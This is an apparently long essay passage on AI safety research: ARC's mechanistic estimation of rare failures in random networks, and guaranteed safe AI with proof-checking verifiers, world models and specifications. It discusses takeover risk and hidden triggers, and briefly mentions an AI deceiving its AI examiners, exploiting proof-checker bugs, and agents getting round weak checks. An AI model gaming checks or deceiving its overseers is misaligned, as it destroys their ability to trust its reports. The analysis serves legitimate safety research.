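ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares analyzing these networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction. The "inductive step", which Hilton expects to be much harder, is to keep the analysis accurate as training changes the weights.

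It is easy to calculate the average output of a very small network without running it. Take again

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

but now let x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ − x₂ is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 2. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), which is 0.56 here. The other neuron has the same average, so the average of y is 1.13.

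A second layer is harder because ReLU has cut off the negative half of each first-layer output, so those outputs are no longer normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second are their variances and covariances, and the third describe how lopsided the distribution is. A normal distribution's cumulants are all zero from the third onwards, so the higher ones measure how far the neurons' outputs are from normal.

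The calculation starts with the inputs, whose cumulants are known, and goes through the network one operation at a time. Multiplying by the weights is straightforward. If zᵢ is the sum of Wᵢₐxₐ over all inputs a, then

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = the sum over all a and b of WᵢₐWⱼ_b Cov(xₐ, x_b),

and the higher cumulants follow the same pattern with more copies of W.

ReLU requires an approximation. If two neurons' inputs are normal with covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is a series in C, C², C³ and so on, with coefficients that depend on each neuron's mean and variance. For two different neurons in a layer of n, C is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 when n is 256. The terms therefore shrink quickly, and the program can drop the later ones.

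This doesn't work for a neuron paired with itself, because its variance doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, so the researchers calculate such terms separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

If the program tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε², their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activations instead of ReLU, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when tracking fourth-order cumulants.

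The theorem limits the average error over all random networks, not the error for any one of them. By the standards of seL4, this is an estimate with a good track record and not a guarantee.

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also matched sampling on other random problems, such as estimating what share of all possible assignments solve a random 3-SAT puzzle. ARC then conjectured that mechanistic estimates can always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps the corresponding sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is true for several problems but false in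 general, with a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem into a public contest with *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random network and estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer, using a limited number of operations. The programs could use any method, including sampling, but ARC expected the best ones not to sample.

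The warm-up round used eight-layer networks, and the best entries seemed to be variations on ARC's method with learned corrections. The first prize round used 32-layer networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in that round tended to be variations on sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, suggests why. In one entrant's measurements, the gain from ARC's method with third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. Another entrant found that a version limited to the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Each layer adds some error to the averages, and later layers pass it on almost undiminished. The survey doesn't cover the methods of the teams at the top of the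 leaderboard, because they had published nothing.

For the second prize round, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. One cumulant method was in about tenth place when its author, 504aldo, published the details in *Everything we tried*.

The first round went against ARC's expectations, but this may matter less for large language models. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a given K, the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first round and 1/64 in the second. For GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, it is 1/128. But a transformer also has parts the method can't yet handle, and its weights are not random, which is a much bigger problem than depth.

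### Estimating rare failures

ARC cares most about events too rare to show up in tests. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their random networks so that each output was 1 when a value exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise. They gave their cumulant method about as much computing time as 5,695 sample runs. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling that many times is worse than guessing that the probability is zero. The cumulant method's typical error was still below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer.

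The method could also help in training, because a program can calculate how the estimate would change if each weight changed slightly. Developers could then train a network to make a disaster less likely even if it had never happened in training. In a first trial, the researchers used such estimates to train a small network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random during training.

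Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton earlier tested two ways to estimate the chance that a small trained language model would produce a particular rare word or fragment. ARC's favoured approach fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolates to the rare outcome. The other searches for inputs that produce the outcome, then corrects for how much more common the search made them. For example, if the search makes some kind of input 1,000 times more common than usual, each hit from that kind counts as a thousandth of a hit. Searching gave better estimates, though both approaches beat plain sampling. Hilton also discusses this result in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

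Developers who want to reduce rare failures today should therefore probably search for bad inputs. But a search can miss a well-hidden trigger. Mechanistic estimates could in principle indicate that such a trigger exists without finding it, but nobody has yet shown this for a trained network of any useful size.

### From random weights to trained ones

Interpretability researchers often trace part of a behaviour and then find that the rest depends on many small, messy effects. ARC starts with random networks because it thinks a reliable way to handle these effects will make it easier to recognise what training adds to a network.

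This research has produced few results for trained networks so far. By November 2025, the researchers had made what the Alignment Research Center called substantial progress on a network with a single, extremely wide hidden layer, in which only the final weights are trained. They didn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for this network, because low-order cumulants matter most in a random network, but training can make high-order ones matter just as much.

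Even very small networks are hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has also tried hard to understand one with 432 weights and failed. ARC's standard for understanding a network is stricter than the one Gross and colleagues met with their 8,300-weight networks, where the account of the algorithm was right but left too much noise for a proof that was both short and tight.

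Researchers at ARC think a good explanation may be a kind of compression. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning method and the random numbers used would reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program would take as long as the original training. ARC tentatively suggests adding a series of longer programs that take less and less time to run.

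The Alignment Research Center's overview calls many of its ideas "half-baked". The researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate. The overview says it will be "a huge red flag" if they keep failing on toy examples.

### Structure that is hidden on purpose

Cryptography also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone can read an explanation off a finished network. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. Most cryptographers believe that such scrambling is possible, and a neural network can be scrambled too, since it is a program. Its weights might then reveal nothing useful beyond what anyone could learn by running it.

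ARC's reply is that a second program could run alongside training and record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. Someone who watches two large primes being multiplied knows the factors of the product, even though they may be impossible to find from the product alone. ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for this setting lets the second program use about as much computing time as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, which is a lot of money but little to pay to avoid a catastrophe.

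This is a good reply for a company that trains its own models from scratch, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished network from a developer they don't trust. It also works only if training adds structure in steps that a program can recognise, and ARC hasn't yet shown how to do that.

The estimator also doesn't have to be able to check the explanation it receives. ARC considers this acceptable because the principle is that estimates will be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. But if one training run in a thousand produced a network with a dangerous behavior that the explanation left out, the average error could still be very small, and the developer of that network would have no warning.

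### Real inputs and real harms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s theorems assume that a network's inputs come from a known mathematical distribution. People's requests to a chatbot don't, and we can't learn how often people ask for homework help by reasoning about the network. ARC proposes to learn such facts from samples and to use mechanistic analysis only for the model. Training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has optimised the world in that way.

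That is reasonable for homework but less convincing for inputs written by attackers, who do try to fool the system, or by other AI systems. ARC has spent little time on this problem, though it thinks the remaining questions are now fairly well defined.

Someone also has to define the event whose probability the estimator calculates. ARC has suggested using a group of AI models to judge whether each output is catastrophic. A model more capable than these examiners might find outputs that deceive them, so even an accurate estimate of how often they object could understate the risk. ARC hopes eventually to detect when an output looks good because of an unusual mechanism, but acknowledges in its overview that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. It calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

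### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, even if it is a network with trillions of weights. At present, researchers have to run GPT-5.6 and count to find out how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem. Christiano believes that they could in principle predict the rate from the weights, just as physicists can eventually explain a surprising result in a simulation of billiard balls. He thinks this bet is very likely to be right.

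The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they discovered by hand. Training discovers far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could explain them. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50 per cent.

The history of mathematics also gives some reason for doubt, because a proof can come long after people notice a pattern. ARC's overview acknowledges that a 19th-century mathematician couldn't have proved either of the assumptions in the prime-factor example. ARC has a partial answer, because it wants explanations good enough for accurate estimates, and those two assumptions give an accurate estimate without a proof. But people chose to study the primes partly for their simple, elegant patterns, whereas training selects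 for whatever improves the score. A network may therefore combine millions of small regularities, each with its own explanation. When readers asked what evidence supported the bet, ARC pointed to examples where its principle seems to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples and more philosophical arguments. Nearly all the worked examples concern random problems, so they are weak evidence about how hard it is to explain something that training has found.

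Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure and some smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work might cut that risk from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

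He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which means during 2027. Such an early test is rare for a theoretical programme. The clearest sign of progress would be an estimator that beats sampling on a network, even a very small one, whose layers have all been trained.

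## Proving a system's actions safe without explaining the network

If Christiano's second bet fails, the largest networks may stay opaque. People could still refuse to act on a network's proposals until they have a proof that doing so is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues built an approach called guaranteed safe AI on this idea. An AI system proposes a plan, a program or a setting for a machine. A separate program, the verifier, accepts the proposal only if there is a proof that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model.

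Let π be the proposal, φ the specification, and ε the highest acceptable chance of violating it. Engineers rarely know exactly how the world works, so they may use a whole set of world models. The verifier has to confirm that

P(π violates φ, according to M) ≤ ε for every model M in the set.

In the strictest case, ε is zero. The network's weights do not appear in this condition, so nobody has to understand them.

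Checking a proposal can be much easier than understanding where it came from. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A program that checks proofs in the language Metamath needs only about 350 lines of Python. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model may be simpler than the skill it is used to judge. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any account of how to play well.

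### The three parts and their grades

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can read | Causal models that a machine has learned and people can test or fully audit | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; at level 5, no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
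| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Formal rules for a few limited properties, or larger ones partly learned or written by AI | Hand-written rules for broad safety properties; at level 7, everything people might want in any situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or a set of tests | Automated searches for failures, the best of which would eventually cover every input | A known degree of coverage in finite time, a sound limit on the chance of failure, or a proof short enough to read |

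A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, as well as a good world model and safety specification, because even a flawless proof about a trained simulator shows only what happens in the simulator. One system can combine world models of different grades, such as a very exact model of its sensors and a cruder one of the people around it.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a generally intelligent AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. A delivery robot's model could allow for a pedestrian stepping in any direction at any moment, without predicting which. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but the robot is slower because it has to prepare for steps that hardly anyone takes.

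Even a carefully built model will sometimes be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most δ at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simple backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state.

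### A vehicle that keeps its stopping distance

Suppose a neural network drives a vehicle along a straight track towards a wall. The vehicle is d metres from the wall and moves at v metres per second. The specification is that d never falls below zero. In the world model, the vehicle accelerates as commanded, and full braking slows it by a = 5 metres per second each second.

It is not enough to check that d is positive now, because a fast vehicle one metre from the wall is certain to hit it. Engineers use a barrier function, a quantity with two properties. The system is safe as long as the quantity is not negative, and some available action always keeps it from becoming negative. Here we can use

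B = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. If B is at least zero, so is d. During full braking, the distance left and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so B stays where it is.

Every half second, the network outputs an acceleration, and the verifier calculates what B would be half a second later if the vehicle used it. If B would be zero or more, the verifier allows the acceleration. Otherwise, it applies the brakes fully. If B is not negative at the start, it can't be negative after any later step, so the vehicle never hits the wall.

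Say the vehicle is 50 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so B is 10. If the network's command is to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, the verifier rejects it, because half a second later the vehicle would be 39.75 metres away and need 44.1 metres to stop. If the command is to hold speed, the vehicle will be 40 metres away and need exactly 40 metres, so the verifier accepts it, but from then on it will accept only full braking. The proof holds even if the network's commands are random or malicious.

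Now suppose the track is icy and the brakes can slow the vehicle by only 4 metres per second every second. The vehicle starts braking 40 metres from the wall but needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. The proof was correct, but it relied on a world model that assumed stronger braking. The engineers could have allowed for ice by using a = 4 in the barrier function, which would cover any brakes at least that good. The vehicle would then need to start braking ten metres earlier, even on dry days.

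A related tool, the Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles into a desired state. Its value keeps falling until the system reaches that state, as v² does while the vehicle brakes to a halt.

Nobody can find such functions by hand for something like a power grid under a neural controller. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that researchers can train a network to propose one and have a small trusted program check it. But the program still has to confirm that the function behaves properly in every state the grid could be in. That again requires proving something about a network, which existing tools do well mainly for small networks.

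### Can people write down the rules of the world?

The vehicle example needed only two numbers and one rule about brakes. Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of guaranteed safe AI, doubts that the approach extends to the dangers people worry about most. His basic objection is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the landing software. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of losing a Mars probe, and the proof doesn't cover the other risks.

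Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both the 2024 paper and an earlier proposal with Tegmark, replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity do give complete rules for everyday conditions, away from places like black holes. Each branch of engineering also has its own simpler models and design rules.

This doesn't solve the practical problem, because people can know the equations and still be unable to calculate with them. Dickson points to a 2022 cell simulation, perhaps the most advanced at the time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus may affect it for years.

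Omohundro is more convincing when he says that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, as the seL4 team did. How much this helps depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, though this wouldn't stop someone from ordering one that isn't listed. They also propose a system that would reject any sequence whose risk of harmful use is too high. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease, which biologists don't have in nearly enough detail. Dickson's criticism is very strong against this broader proposal but mostly doesn't apply to the narrower one.

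Dickson also objects that predictions need accurate data about the initial state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about one millionth of a human brain. He complains that Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem in a footnote, where they propose inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing cautiously for error.

Sometimes approximate knowledge is enough for a proof. If the vehicle's distance sensor may be off by a metre, the engineers can subtract a metre from d. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. Its total energy stays constant, so if we know only that the energy is at most E and the spring's stiffness is k, we can prove that the weight will never move more than √(2E/k) from its resting point. But nobody knows of a comparable quantity for a human body or an economy, where small initial errors may grow until the prediction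 is useless. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within set limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and they argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can model it well enough to check the plans. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI trying to do harm needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas the verifier must be right about every plan it approves.

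Searching for good plans makes model errors more dangerous. If an AI considers millions of plans and submits the one that does its task best, it will tend to pick plans that exploit those errors. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for specifications, which may have to be highly accurate once a capable system optimises against them.

Even a correct proof may describe a different system from the one in use. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits match the design, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't confirm which program is answering. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continual inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal includes hardware that erases its secret keys when anyone tampers with it, which would help. But Ammann still lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about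 "the system in question, and not some other system".

### Cost and competition

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this problem when the verifier checks only the system's proposed actions. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the difficulty, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer people to spend that time working out directly which threats are serious and why.

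Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them true. The two methods also overlap, since a team that lists its threats carefully has done part of the work of writing a specification.

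Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition is harder to answer. Some supporters want to use AI to write verified software that people would rely on instead of generally capable AI. He expects ordinary machine learning to keep outperforming that software at some tasks, so people will keep using it for them. He also thinks the distinction between a tool and an agent is fragile, because someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer.

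One approach is to train a network, then turn what it has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, and an automatic method then extracted a Python program from it. They proved that the program adds two numbers of any length correctly, without having to prove anything about the network itself. But people already knew what correct addition is, and nobody has done anything similar for a network that holds a conversation.

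Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost to fall with repeated use. Developers must repeat a thorough set of tests for each new system, but they could use the same specifications and verification tools many times. Such reuse is plausible for aircraft controllers or encryption software, where the requirements change slowly, but much less so for a general assistant, whose users keep finding new uses for it.

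### Proof becomes cheap

Dickson agreed that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought that only superintelligence would help much with guarantees against serious threats, if AI ever did. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match someone with a PhD at proving theorems by 2026, a forecast that was too cautious about theorem proving itself.

In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it skips steps that human experts can fill in, and a computer-checked proof must include every step. Mathematicians had been working on a complete version since 2024 and expected it to take years. According to Anthropic, the agents finished in 11 days. They wrote 13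 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical account, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, was a larger job. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, produced a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair.

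Both projects translated proofs that people already had. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an independent check that compiled all 175,187 files and ran the result through a second checker by a different author.

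People could trust the Fermat proof well before they understood it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November, and it still left thirteen steps unproved and relied on the Lean version for them. Guaranteed safe AI needs this kind of trust, because the verifier has to accept arguments that may be too long for anyone to follow. The Fermat proof is 65 times as long as the original seL4 proof, though their lines are not equivalent, and it took less than two weeks instead of 20 person-years.

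This approach still assumes that the proof checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since repaired, that made Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An AI system rewarded for proofs might find and exploit such bugs. It is much harder to get a false proof past several independently written checkers at once, so it is better to use more than one, as the mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis.

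### Someone still has to say what to prove

Even when proofs are easy to produce, there is still the problem Green described of making sure that a theorem means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort on Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One can write the theorem in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. Buzzard notes that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

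Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement of the classification theorem, however, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. He thinks the AI's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the groups on the list had the wrong definition, the theorem would probably be false and so have no proof.

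Leaving a requirement out of a safety specification usually makes the specification easier to satisfy, so a proof can succeed even though something important is missing. Suppose we ask for a program that sorts a list and specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. We also have to require that the output contains the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but in a plan to run a hospital or a power grid, the missing requirement may be something nobody thought of until the plan violated it.

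By 2026, AI agents could prove properties of real software with little human help, but the proofs did not catch every defect. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study existing code, write specifications for it and try to prove them, with almost no human labour. They proved more than 1,200 theorems on three real codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Other agents have written verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof, with an estimated 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand. The prover missed some defects, which people found through ordinary tests or by reviewing the specifications, and the agents tried to get round weak checks.

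The benchmark *VeriBench* asks AI agents to do the whole job, including writing the specifications. An AI judge estimated that the theorems written by three leading agents covered at most 11 per cent of what the reference theorems covered. An agent can prove many true theorems about a program without proving the property its users depend on. *VeriBench* concludes that writing specifications may be at least as serious a bottleneck as finding proofs.

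Parts of the system outside the proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed many unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The test exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had not covered.

It is still uncertain how common verified software will become. Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) that it was still expensive enough to be rare in production. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software, verification will speed companies up by replacing months of testing. That seems likely for software whose purpose engineers can state exactly, but much less likely for a chatbot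 that must never give harmful advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions disagree. If one version of a rule lets a hospital system postpone an operation and the other doesn't, doctors can decide which they meant. This is probably the most promising way to speed up writing specifications, which is the slow part, but people still have to judge each case, and they can judge only the cases the AI shows them.

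### Britain's £59 million attempt

The British government has paid for a direct test of these ideas through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the plan it published in early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

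The plan had three strands: building the mathematical language and software for world models, specifications and proofs; developing specialised AI to use those tools; and applying them to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains.

ARIA dropped the second strand before it had properly begun because general-purpose AI was advancing so quickly. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, and they cancelled the competition. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside, about 30 per cent of the whole budget, to the tools.

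ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for physical systems as well, though existing projects continued. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to release AI than letting the public talk to a general-purpose model. This relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA wrote had been falsified by rapid progress. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

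In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an earlier American project in which expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, and verified components such as seL4 withstood them. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

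ARIA's programme had mixed results as a test of planning ahead. Its planners knew in 2024 that AI would improve, but they underestimated how fast. Spending the money on specialised AI would have been the mistake Ord warned about, working on something that later tools make easy. They avoided most of the waste by cancelling that work early. The mathematical tools kept their value because they do not depend on which AI uses them, and better AI makes them more useful. We don't yet know whether they will work as intended, since the programme runs until the end of 2027.

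The failed assumption about how companies would release AI matters more for safety. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to go through it, and even proofs that were very easy to produce would not make a developer install one. A verified firewall avoids this problem because the people who run a power station can install it themselves, and it works against attackers' AI systems of any design. But its guarantee covers much less. The firewall can block a forbidden connection, but it can't block a message that persuades an engineer to open a permitted one.
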